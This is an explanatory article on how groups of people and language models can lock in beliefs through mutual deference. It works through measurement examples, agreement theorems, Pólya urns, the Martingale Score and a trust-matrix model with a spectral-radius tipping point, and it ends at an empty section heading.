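# Belief lock-in in groups of people and AI systems

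## Beliefs, deference and agreement: the basic ideas

Belief lock-in is the state in which a group's members keep deferring to one another and, as a result, hold a belief so firmly that further evidence no longer changes it. The subject draws on older work in statistics and economics about how rational people should combine their own observations with what others tell them. That work now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from a population's opinions and pass opinions back to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

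Whether they are right depends on who listens to whom and how much weight the listeners give to what they hear. An example with two people and a table shows why.

### Combining two measurements

Ana and Ben measure the same table. Ana's tape is poor, and her readings scatter around the true length with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 2 cm. Ben's have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Ana reads 200 cm and Ben reads 203 cm.

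Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a simple answer here if the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, if one person's error has no connection with the other's, and if neither had an opinion about the table beforehand. Each reading counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For estimates m₁ and m₂ with precisions p₁ and p₂:

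combined estimate = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

combined precision = p₁ + p₂

Ana's precision is 1/4, or 0.25, and Ben's is 1. The combined estimate is therefore (0.25 × 200 + 1 × 203) / 1.25 = 202.4 cm. Its precision is 1.25, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.89 cm. Ben's typical error alone is 1 cm, so even he gains a little accuracy by taking Ana's measurement into account, although his tape is better.

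Qiu and colleagues apply this rule to groups of any size. They distinguish an agent's private belief, which is based only on its own observations, from its aggregate belief, which also includes what others report. Other agents see only the aggregate belief. An agent that doesn't fully trust another can multiply the precision the other claims by a factor below one before adding it in. The group's trust matrix lists these factors for every pair of agents.

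### When the report is an echo

Suppose Ana tells Ben her reading, Ben combines it with his own, and Ben then tells Ana the result, 202.4 cm with precision 1.25. Ana treats this as an independent opinion and combines it with her own 200 cm. But a fifth of the weight in Ben's figure came from her reading, so she has counted that reading twice. If she passes her new figure to Ben and he combines it with his reading in the same way, the error grows.

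| Who has just updated | Estimate (cm) | Claimed precision | Claimed typical error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, first time | 202.4 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Ana, first time | 202.0 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Ben, second time | 202.4 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Ana, second time | 202.2 | 2.75 | 0.60 |
| Ben, tenth time | 202.4 | 12.50 | 0.28 |

Nobody has measured the table since the start. Ben's estimate is still 202.4 cm, which is the best guess from the two readings. Only its claimed precision has changed, and by his tenth update that precision is ten times what the evidence supports.

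Ben's inflated precision makes him revise his estimate too little when new evidence arrives. Suppose a carpenter measures the table with a tape as good as Ben's and reads 200 cm. Someone who had counted the first two readings once each would move from 202.4 to 201.3 cm, but Ben, with his claimed precision of 12.5, moves only to 202.2 cm.

Ana could have prevented this by subtracting her own contribution from Ben's report, which would have left her with his reading of 203 cm at precision 1. To do so, she would have to know that he used her number and how much weight he gave it. Two people can easily sort that out by talking, but it is much harder once an opinion has passed through forty people or through a summary that leaves out names. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use the term correlation neglect for updating on neighbours'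 opinions without reasoning about how their information is linked.

### Why people defer anyway

Deference can still be sensible. If Ana had ignored Ben, her typical error would have been 2 cm instead of 0.89 cm. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced on the blog Econlib, point out that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Listening to the summary takes far less effort than collecting the knowledge again.

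*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives a precise version of the case for deference. It studies learners arranged in a network, each of whom sees only some of the facts about a case, together with the predictions of the learners just before it. Each learner fits a model to past cases whose answers are known. The average squared error never rises along any path through the network. Intuitively, this is because a learner can always copy the prediction it receives, so it never has to do worse than its predecessor.

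The network in that result has no loops, so no learner's view ever comes back to it. The learners also check their predecessors' predictions against the right answers, which shows them how much weight those predictions deserve. Ana and Ben have neither safeguard. They go wrong because they defer without allowing for their own views coming back to them.

### Agreement, confidence and correctness

After ten rounds, Ana and Ben agree to within a millimetre, and each claims a typical error of about 3 mm. The table may still be 200 cm long, in which case both estimates are wrong.

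Agreement is how close people's estimates are to each other, confidence is how much precision they claim, and correctness is how close the estimates are to the true value. Each can occur without the others. For example, two people can agree that they have no idea, and a hesitant person can be right. A group that agrees on a wrong belief has a false consensus.

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) define agreement and accuracy separately. Two people agree, to within some tolerance, if the expected squared distance between their estimates is small. They are accurate if each estimate is close to what both would believe after sharing everything they know. Accuracy is judged against this pooled evidence because nobody can do better with the evidence available. Pooled evidence can still mislead, as it would if both people had measured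 something with stretched tapes.

### What rational people reach by talking

The best-known result on agreement is about people who reason without error. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two such people have the same prior (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) and their posteriors for some event (their probabilities after seeing evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

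In Aumann's example, both people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One then sees a toss land heads and the other sees a different toss land tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The inference is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. Three heads and a tail give 2/3, just as a single head does, so the number alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. They would have to keep exchanging revised numbers until they agreed.

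The endless regress in the definition matters, as another of Aumann's examples shows, recast here with cards. Someone draws one card from four, numbered 1 to 4. Ana learns only whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both want the probability that the card is the 1 or the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Ana answers 1/2 and Ben, left with three possible cards, answers 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, but they still differ because Ben cannot be sure that Ana knows his. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, and then Ana would have to allow for the 4, in which case Ben would be certain. They reach agreement by saying their answers aloud. Once Ben says "1/3", Ana knows the card is not the 4, whether she was told low or high. If she had been told high, she would now answer 0, so when she repeats 1/2, Ben rules out the 3 and also answers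 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two share a prior and each can be in only finitely many states of information. They also found that the agreed probability can differ from the one the two would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

Kong and Schoenebeck use a version of the following example, as do Frongillo and colleagues. Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin in secret and want to know whether the two coins match. Ana sees heads and puts the chance of a match at 1/2. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Ben learns nothing from her announcement, and she likewise learns nothing from his. They agree at once and have no reason to change their minds, although they would know the answer for certain if they showed each other the coins. Kong and Schoenebeck call this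 a false consensus too, which stretches the term, since 1/2 is what each of them should believe after seeing only one coin.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, and in their setting a single exchange gives the same result as pooling the evidence with probability one. The coin example shows why. If Ben's coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Ana will announce 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so Ben can tell how her coin landed. This relies on people stating exact probabilities and drawing inferences from the second decimal place. If Ana rounds both numbers to "about even", Ben again learns nothing about her coin.

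Whether agreement pools everyone's information also depends on the kind of evidence people hold. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that it does when, given the outcome, one person's evidence provides no information about another's. Frongillo and colleagues proved a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns, where learning what Ana saw is worth less to someone who already knows what Ben saw. The coins are far from meeting this second condition, since either coin is useless alone but the two together are decisive. The tape readings meet the first condition, because Ana's error is unrelated to Ben's once the true length is given. Two ideal reasoners with those tapes would have stopped at 202.4 cm and a typical error of 0.89 cm, because an ideal reasoner remembers who said what and never counts a reading twice. Aumann's theorem and the later results that build on it therefore don't cover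 double counting, which is the error on which Qiu and colleagues base their model.

An observer can't always tell whether a conversation is rational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational exchange, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who claims certainty. In one of its examples, the two parties take turns answering 1/4, four times in all, and then both move to 3/4. Their beliefs look settled while they repeat 1/4, but each repetition rules out some possibilities.

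### Convergence to the truth

Agreement concerns people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. Convergence to the truth means that, with probability one, a belief approaches the true value as evidence accumulates.

For one person, the result follows from the law of large numbers. If Ana measures the table repeatedly, the average of her readings approaches the true length with probability one. After 100 readings, her precision is 25 and her typical error is 0.2 cm. The simplest version of the law assumes that the readings are independent and that their errors average out to zero. If her tape has stretched by a centimetre, she will grow more confident in a length that is a centimetre off. The result also requires her to keep measuring and to give each new reading its due weight.

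The classic result on agreement between people with different starting opinions is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. Suppose two observers watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible (a condition called mutual absolute continuity). Then each is certain that the difference between their forecasts of the whole future will shrink to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition as being "not too opinionated".

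Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins watched by a sceptic, who at first expected heads about 11 per cent of the time, and an optimist, who expected 89 per cent. On a scale from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1 (wholly incompatible forecasts), the gap between them still averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. If one observer is certain that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the other is certain of 75 per cent, the gap stays at 1 for ever, because neither will revise their estimate whatever the tosses show.

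Two people's opinions can also merge and remain wrong if they share a mistaken model. An observer's forecasts merge with the real process if the observer's prior allows for that process in the same technical sense.

Blackwell and Dubins assume different priors and shared evidence, while Aumann assumes a shared prior and different evidence. Neither result covers people who have private evidence and also hear others' conclusions without knowing where those conclusions came from.

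### The loop between people and language models

Someone who consults a chatbot is in roughly the same position. Developers train language models on what people write and on people's ratings of the models' answers. People then ask the models for advice, adopt some of what they read, and write and rate again, and later models learn from the result. According to Qiu and colleagues, developers wrongly assume that the models have not influenced the ratings, while users wrongly assume that the model is an objective third party, overlooking that it learned from people like themselves. A user's opinion can thus enter the model and come back as apparent confirmation. The user then makes Ana's error, with the model in Ben's place. The parallel is weaker when a model learns from something other than human opinion, or when users check its answers against the facts. Qiu and colleagues say that both work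 against lock-in, but leave open how they interact with the loop.

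## Defining lock-in and telling it apart from convergence to the truth

Ben is too sure of his 202.4 cm, but he can still learn. If the carpenter took thirteen readings of 200 cm, Ben's estimate would fall to about 201.2 cm, even with his claimed precision of 12.5. Someone who had counted the evidence correctly would have reached 200.2 cm. Ben is only slow to learn, and lock-in is a stronger condition than that. The term comes from economics, where it explains why a market can settle on one technology and stay there.

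### Lock-in by historical accident

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. He showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best. When this happens, nobody could have predicted the outcome from supply and demand, and ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily change it. Arthur set out the steps of this argument in an early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

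Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each chooses whichever is worth more to them on arrival and keeps it. Suppose the natural preference is worth 3 points and every earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. Until one technology is four adopters ahead, people follow their own tastes, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is four ahead, even people who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everyone who arrives after that chooses A and its lead keeps growing. With probability one, either A or B eventually gets four ahead, which takes 16 adopters on average with these numbers.

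The result depends on returns that increase with adoption. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more once builders have used up the good dam sites. People then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two end up with equal shares regardless of the order in which people arrive.

Arthur defines two properties that the market loses under increasing returns. An outcome is ergodic if almost any two sequences of chance events lead to the same market shares in the long run. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoff, made at any stage, can still affect later choices. Suppose A has a lead of 100. A subsidy of 5 points for B changes nobody's choice, but a subsidy of more than 103 points makes everyone choose B. The market is therefore inflexible, and the subsidy needed to move it rises with each new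 adopter.

Ben's claimed precision grew in much the same way each time he heard back from Ana. But Arthur's adopters have a good reason to follow the crowd, because a technology really does become more useful as it becomes more popular. In one of his illustrations, drivers on an island all end up using the same side of the road, which makes that side the right one for the next driver. By contrast, the number of people who believe that a table is 203 cm long has no effect on its length.

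### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simpler model of how early chance events can determine a long-run outcome. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The same process can describe opinions in a town that starts with two residents, one who thinks the well is safe (red) and one who thinks it is unsafe (black). Each newcomer adopts the opinion of a resident picked at random, and nobody tests the well.

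The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. If that is red too, the third is red with probability 3/4. The probability of three reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds and a black also have probability 1/12 each, so the probability of drawing two reds and a black in any order is 1/4. By symmetry, one red and two blacks have probability 1/4, and so do three blacks.

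Mailler (2023) shows in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that after any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely. She also explains that the share of red in any one urn converges with probability one. Before the first draw, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Early draws matter most because the urn is still nearly empty. The table shows how far the final share of red typically ends up from 75 per cent (one standard deviation) if the urn is three-quarters red now.

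| Balls in the urn now | Red | Black | Typical distance of the final share from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 19 points |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 points |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 1.4 points |

Unlike Arthur's market, which ends up with a single technology, this urn keeps both colours. The outcome changes if newcomers favour the majority more strongly. Suppose each newcomer asks three residents and adopts the view that at least two of them hold. If 60 per cent of the town thinks the well is safe, a newcomer has about a 65 per cent chance of thinking so too, and the majority grows until almost everyone agrees. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews the general model, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the share of black balls. According to this review, Arthur, working with Ermoliev and Kaniovskii, was one of several people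 who discovered the model independently.

In some urns, the early draws don't affect the final proportions. In one of Mailler's examples, drawing the first colour adds two balls of that colour and one of the second, while drawing the second colour adds three of the first and two of the second. The first colour's share always settles at about 63%, even if the urn starts with a million balls of one colour and a single ball of the other.

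### Definitions in use

A group's belief is locked in when further evidence no longer changes it, given the way the members currently update. This definition keeps only Arthur's idea of inflexibility, so a locked-in belief may be true or false and need not result from an accident.

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" in several ways. They first describe it as a state in which a belief holds "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives dwindle. They then define it formally as irreversible entrenchment. Their hypothesis adds that the belief is false and hard to change with opposing evidence. They set out to prove that, if mutual trust is strong enough, the group's estimate has zero probability of converging to the true value. That result doesn't depend on whether the belief is dominant or how large the error is, so an estimate that settles very close to the truth still meets the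 condition. For example, a group that took a thousand careful readings before its members began to defer to one another could lock in a very accurate estimate.

Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, uses a broader working definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it stays stable for a long time, within limits that researchers set case by case. Even a physical structure such as the Great Wall of China qualifies. This definition is useful because historians can check it against records, and because it covers customs and institutions as well as beliefs. However, how long a belief has lasted doesn't show whether people would give it up if someone produced evidence against it. The definition would also count the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun as locked in, because people have held it for centuries.

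### Three strengths of "irreversible"

A group's belief can be irreversible in three senses, from weakest to strongest. It is self-sustaining if it never returns to what the evidence supports while members keep updating as they do now and evidence keeps arriving at its usual rate. It is evidence-proof if no amount of evidence that anyone could realistically collect would bring it back. It is permanent if it would survive even a change in who trusts whom.

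The thirteen readings show that Ben's belief is not evidence-proof. In a larger group, though, an opinion can return through several people at once, and claimed precision can double every round. Starting from 1.25, it would pass 1.3 million after twenty rounds, and the carpenter would need about that many readings to move the group's estimate halfway to the right figure. After another twenty rounds, the number needed would be more than a trillion. Evidence arriving at a steady rate cannot keep up with this growth, so a self-sustaining belief of this kind soon becomes evidence-proof too.

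It still isn't permanent. Suppose the members learn what has happened and start to discount each other's reports, so that each round halves the precision they have inherited instead of doubling it. Twenty rounds of halving undo twenty rounds of doubling, and the members' own measurements count again. This works only if they have kept those measurements or can take new ones. Agents in Qiu and colleagues' model can do both, because each keeps a separate private belief and goes on observing. The paper extends its theorem to trust that varies over time, but only if the trust changes slowly and stays strong throughout, so neither version covers a sharp cut in trust.

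| Definition | What counts as lock-in | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur, for markets | Small changes in payoff no longer affect anyone's choice | Self-sustaining, but a large enough push reverses it |
| Qiu and colleagues, in words | A dominant and persistent belief; irreversible entrenchment | "Irreversible" suggests permanent; "hard to change with opposing evidence" is close to evidence-proof |
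| Qiu and colleagues, in the theorem | The estimate has no chance of approaching the truth | Self-sustaining, and in practice soon evidence-proof |
| Formation Research | A feature stays stable for a long time | None of the three, only duration |

The definition above requires only that a belief be self-sustaining. This is the most that a model with fixed updating rules can establish, and it leaves open whether people could escape the belief by changing those rules.

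### Firm beliefs that are well founded

True beliefs resist evidence too. If Ana measured the table 10,000 times with her poor tape, her precision would be 2,500, and one more reading 3 cm from her average would move her estimate by 0.0003 cm. Similarly, chemists don't revise their view of what water is made of when a student's experiment goes wrong. If resistance to evidence were enough for lock-in, most of established science would be locked in.

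Ana's confidence differs from lock-in partly because she would change her mind if contrary readings kept coming. Another 10,000 readings that averaged 3 cm above her estimate would raise it by 1.5 cm, because she gives each reading its due weight. But an outsider can rarely supply 10,000 readings to test whether a confident group would also change its mind.

A better way to tell the two apart is a counterfactual test of whether the group would now believe something different if the truth had been different. Ana passes because if the table had been 1 cm longer, her readings would have averaged about 1 cm more, and so would her estimate. The town with the well fails because its newcomers would have copied the same answers even if the water had been poisonous. The well may still be safe, since a group can fail the test and be right by luck.

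The test needs a second part, as Ana and Ben's original two readings show. Had the table been 10 cm longer, they would have read 210 and 213 cm and agreed on 212.4 cm. Their belief would therefore depend on the truth even if they refused to ever look at another measurement. But it also depends on the errors in those two readings, so we must also check whether the group would believe the same thing if the truth were the same but accidents such as these errors had been different. In a group that is converging to the truth, accidents matter less and less as evidence accumulates. In the locked-in groups that Qiu and colleagues model, the errors in the early readings permanently affect what the group believes.

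Nobody can change the past to run this test, and records of what people believed are a poor substitute. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, examined the same difficulty in the study of careers. A scientist's run of successes may come from talent, or from early luck that led to further success. The Pólya urn can model luck, with red as success and black as failure. Talent can be modelled as a fixed, hidden probability of success that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both models give every sequence of successes and failures exactly the same probability. For success, success, failure, the urn gives 1/12, and the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p is also 1/12. They prove more generally that every model based on a fixed hidden talent has a counterpart in which the chance of success depends only on past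 results and which produces the same statistics.

The same result applies to the well. In a hypothetical second town, each newcomer tests the water with a kit that shows "safe" with a fixed probability that depends on the water. If that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the second town's answers have the same statistics as those of the town where people copy each other. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which town is which, even with records from a thousand towns of each kind.

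The towns do react differently when someone interferes. Suppose a researcher paid fifty people to move in and call the well unsafe. Later answers would shift towards "unsafe" in a town where newcomers copy earlier answers, but not in one where they test the water and trust only the kit. Experiments are valuable for studying lock-in because a researcher can plant an opinion, or change the facts, and see what follows.

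### Different endings from the same start

Researchers who can run the same process many times can check directly how much its outcome depends on chance. Qiu and colleagues simulated their model fifteen times at each of three levels of trust. The group's estimate moved toward the true value in every run with trust slightly below the tipping point, and converged on a false value in every run with trust slightly above it.

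Arthur cites the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior design that survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought it, and mentions a report that a rival layout was 35 per cent faster. Other economists have contested claims of this kind. Such arguments last partly because it is hard to prove that an accident decided the outcome without a second history in which the rival got the early start.

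Even if every rerun ends in the same place, the group may not have found the truth. Mailler's urn ends at the same 63-to-37 split every time, but only because of the rule for adding balls. Comparing reruns can reveal dependence on chance, but not an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a stretched tape.

### Confidence and the evidence behind it

When people state how sure they are, we can compare their confidence with the number of independent observations behind it. Ben claimed a precision of 12.5, but the readings behind it were worth only 1.25. Qiu and colleagues prove that claimed precision grows in step with the evidence when trust is weak, but grows exponentially when trust is strong, even though the evidence still grows only steadily.

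However, a group can be overconfident without being locked in. In their simulations exactly at the tipping point, the groups became overconfident but still moved towards the truth. The comparison also requires someone to count the independent observations, and ten newspapers may all rely on the same source. It doesn't work for the copying town, because nobody there states a degree of confidence.

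### Loss of diversity

A fall in the variety of opinions is easier to measure, and Qiu and colleagues use it as an early sign of lock-in, while noting that it is a weaker condition. But learning also reduces variety. Suppose a hundred people each measure the table with a tape like Ana's. After a hundred readings each, their estimates are spread only a tenth as widely as after the first, even though nobody has deferred to anyone. The merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins proved is also a desirable loss of diversity.

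Lock-in can also occur without much loss of diversity. The share of red balls in the Pólya urn may settle at 55 per cent, with both opinions still present and the balance between them almost fixed. A fall in diversity is therefore a reason to look more closely, starting with whether the group had new evidence at the time.

### Predictable changes of mind

Rational people cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move on average. If Ana expects that reading a report tomorrow will, on average, make her more confident that the well is safe, she should be more confident today. This is called the martingale property, and it means that the expected value of a future belief, given the present belief, equals the present belief.

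Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a well is safe, and she has a test kit that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. There is a 56 per cent chance that the kit will show "safe", which should raise her belief to about 86 per cent, and a 44 per cent chance that it will show "unsafe", which should lower it to about 27 per cent. Weighted by how likely each result is, her belief after the test averages 60 per cent, the same as before. Now suppose she accepts a "safe" result but explains away an "unsafe" one and stays at 60 per cent. Her belief after the test now averages about 74 per cent. Anyone who knew her habits could have predicted before the test that she would probably end up more convinced.

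*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a measure for language models. It defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning, whatever the evidence. The researchers record a model's belief on many questions before and after it reasons, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief. The score is the slope of that line, which should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts ten points higher will, on average, move one point further up. The measure doesn't require correct answers, so it is useful for questions that nobody has settled.

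The Pólya urn passes this test. Take an urn with three red balls and one black. With probability 3/4 the next draw raises the share of red to 4/5, and with probability 1/4 it lowers the share to 3/5. The expected share is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, exactly what it was. The same holds for any mixture. With r red balls among n, the expected share after the next draw is:

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

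So the share of red never moves in a predictable direction, but it settles at a value that depends largely on early chance events. Mailler uses the martingale property to prove that the share settles.

In Aumann's coin example, the observer who has seen one head puts the chance of another at 2/3. An urn that has given one red ball is also 2/3 red. The two numbers stay equal as long as the tosses and draws match. The observer's number approaches the coin's real bias, while the urn's approaches a value that reflects nothing outside the urn. A test based only on how the numbers move therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

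The test does detect the effect in the town where newcomers ask three residents. When 60 per cent of residents say "safe", the next newcomer will say "safe" with a probability of about 65 per cent, so the majority's share predictably tends to rise. The test therefore detects people who lean further towards what they or their neighbours already believe, but misses people who copy views in exact proportion to how common they are.

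The test also misses beliefs that have stopped moving. If a group ignores all evidence, its belief never changes, so there is no movement to predict and the slope is zero. The test therefore works best while a belief is still hardening. A positive score can mislead too, if someone picked the questions with hindsight. If the favourite turned out to be right on every question chosen, even perfectly rational forecasters would have moved towards their first leanings.

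### Values

Some of the beliefs that people most fear locking in aren't estimates of a measurable quantity. Qiu and colleagues mention slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs on which a population might converge where there is no objective truth. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, and even those who think they do have no agreed method for finding them. Without one, nobody can show whether a group has converged to the truth or to a false consensus, and the first part of the counterfactual test can't be applied because there is nothing to vary.

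The core of the definition still applies when arguments and experience replace measurements. A society's acceptance of slavery is locked in if, given whom its members listen to, nothing that enslaved people say or do changes it. The three strengths also apply. This acceptance may be self-sustaining while slaveholders hear only each other, but may still give way once they or their children begin to listen to other people.

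Dependence on accident also still makes sense, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. Arthur points out that the clock in Florence cathedral, made in 1433, had hands that turned anticlockwise, and that this convention disappeared after about 1550. Nobody is worse off because clocks now turn the other way. Calling a lock-in of values bad requires judging the values themselves, so Formation Research separates negative lock-ins, which are harmful or oppressive, from neutral and positive ones. It finds positive lock-ins hard to identify because later generations may reject what an earlier one would gladly have made permanent.

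A modified counterfactual test is still possible. Would the group now hold a different view if the people affected had objected, or if the opposing arguments had been better? Experimenters can study this without deciding who is right by giving some groups strong arguments and others weak ones. He and colleagues likewise apply their score to posts from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state strong opinions and invite others to argue against them. The score has the same blind spots there as elsewhere, so someone whom no argument ever moves would get a perfect score of zero.

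## A model of mutual trust and its tipping point

In the model Qiu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, one number calculated from who trusts whom determines whether a group locks in. If the number is below 1, every member's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, errors in the earliest observations permanently influence the group's belief.

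### How the agents update

N agents, who may be people or AI systems, estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the length of a table. In each round, every agent takes a new reading with an independent, normally distributed error. After t rounds, agent i's private belief xᵢ(t) is the average of its own t readings. We choose units in which each reading's error has a variance of 1, so the precision of this belief is t.

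Each agent also hears the aggregate beliefs that others held one round earlier. It multiplies the precision that agent j claims by its trust in j, written wᵢⱼ, and then combines everything as Ana and Ben combined their tapes. Its new claimed precision q and new estimate m are:

qᵢ(t) = t + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t − 1)

mᵢ(t) = [t xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t − 1) mⱼ(t − 1)] / qᵢ(t)

Σⱼ means a sum over all agents j, and the trust matrix W contains all the wᵢⱼ. If wᵢⱼ is 0, agent i cannot hear j or ignores it. If it is 0.5, i thinks j's readings are noisier than j claims and gives them half weight. At 1, i accepts j's claims as stated, and above 1 it trusts j more than itself.

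The rule would be right if every report contained only evidence the listener lacked. The agents assume this even when their own readings come back to them.

### An agent that hears its own echo

The simplest case has a single agent. Suppose Ana writes her current estimate in a notebook every evening, and every morning she mistakes the entry for someone else's and gives it weight w. Her claimed precision then follows

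q(t) = w q(t − 1) + t

With w = 1, it goes 1, 3, 6, 10 and reaches 55 after ten readings. With w = 2, it goes 1, 4, 11, 26 and reaches 2,036 after ten readings. The table compares the number of readings she claims with the number of properly counted readings that would give her actual accuracy.

| Weight w on the echo | Claimed after 10 readings | Really worth | Claimed after 100 readings | Really worth |
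|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 9.7 | 198 | 99.7 |
| 1 | 55 | 7.9 | 5,050 | 75 |
| 1.1 | 75 | 7.1 | 1.5 million | 21 |
| 2 | 2,036 | 3.0 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 3.0 |

At w = 0.5, Ana is about twice as confident as she should be but loses almost no accuracy. For any w below 1, her overconfidence levels off at a factor of 1/(1 − w), which is ten at w = 0.9, and her estimate still reaches the truth. At w = 1, her overconfidence grows without limit, but her estimate still reaches the truth at about three quarters of the normal speed. At w = 2, the last ninety readings do not improve her estimate.

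To see why, follow one reading. In the round when Ana takes it, it counts once. In the next round it counts once in her own records and w times in the echo, which makes 1 + w, and a round later it counts 1 + w + w² times. After t rounds, reading number j has therefore counted

1 + w + w² + … + w^(t − j) = (w^(t − j + 1) − 1) / (w − 1) times.

If w is below 1, this sum approaches 1/(1 − w) for every reading that isn't very recent. All the old readings then count equally, and their average approaches the true value. If w is above 1, the largest power dominates, so the first reading ends up with w times the influence of the second, the second with w times that of the third, and so on. The influences must add up to 1, and since 1/w + 1/w² + 1/w³ + … = 1/(w − 1), the final weight on reading j is

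(w − 1) / w^j

At w = 2, the weights on the first three readings are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the final estimate is the sum of the squared weights:

(w − 1)² × (1/w² + 1/w⁴ + …) = (w − 1)² / (w² − 1) = (w − 1) / (w + 1)

A single reading has variance 1, so Ana's final estimate is only as good as (w + 1)/(w − 1) independent readings, no matter how many she takes. That is 3 readings at w = 2, 21 at w = 1.1 and 201 at w = 1.01.

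The change at w = 1 is sharp only in the very long run. If Ana's w is 0.99, her estimate after a hundred readings is as accurate as one based on 81 independent readings, but she claims the accuracy of about 3,700. If her w is 1.01, the figures are 68 and about 7,200. In both cases she is overconfident and her estimate is fairly good, so someone who had watched both for a hundred days would have trouble telling in which one she was going to stop learning.

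### The theorem for groups

In a group, an agent's claimed precision includes what others told it, what others had told them, and so on. If q(t) and p(t) stand for the lists of all the agents' claimed and private precisions, the updating rule unrolls into

q(t) = p(t) + W p(t − 1) + W² p(t − 2) + …

Each multiplication by W passes evidence on once more, scaled by the listeners' trust. The oldest evidence has been passed on the most times. The spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether that evidence fades or grows. It is the factor by which precision eventually grows or shrinks per round when agents only pass it on.

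According to the theorem, every agent's estimate converges to the truth with probability one if the spectral radius is below 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's estimate has no chance of doing so.

Ana and Ben took each other's reports at face value, which gives a spectral radius of exactly 1. Ben's claimed precision therefore rose by 1.25 at each update instead of multiplying. If the carpenter joins them and all three take each other's reports at face value, each person listens to two others and the spectral radius is 2, which is past the tipping point.

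The notebook calculation also applies to groups in which everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, as long as the beliefs settle. The spectral radius, ρ, replaces w. If the agents also have equal influence, their shared final estimate is as accurate as N(ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1) independent readings.

For three people with equally good tapes who trust each other fully, this comes to 9 readings. For ten such people it comes to 12.5, hardly more than the ten readings they took in the first round. Yet by the tenth round each of them claims a precision of about 490 million. If the ten cut their trust in each other from 1 to about 0.12, ρ falls to 1.1 and their estimates end up as accurate as 210 readings would make them.

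Qiu and colleagues describe the outcome above the tipping point as a confident false belief. "False" here means "not exactly true", and an estimate as accurate as one based on 210 readings is good enough for many purposes. But even a mild case is dangerous, because the group's confidence stops it from correcting whatever error remains.

### One adviser and many users

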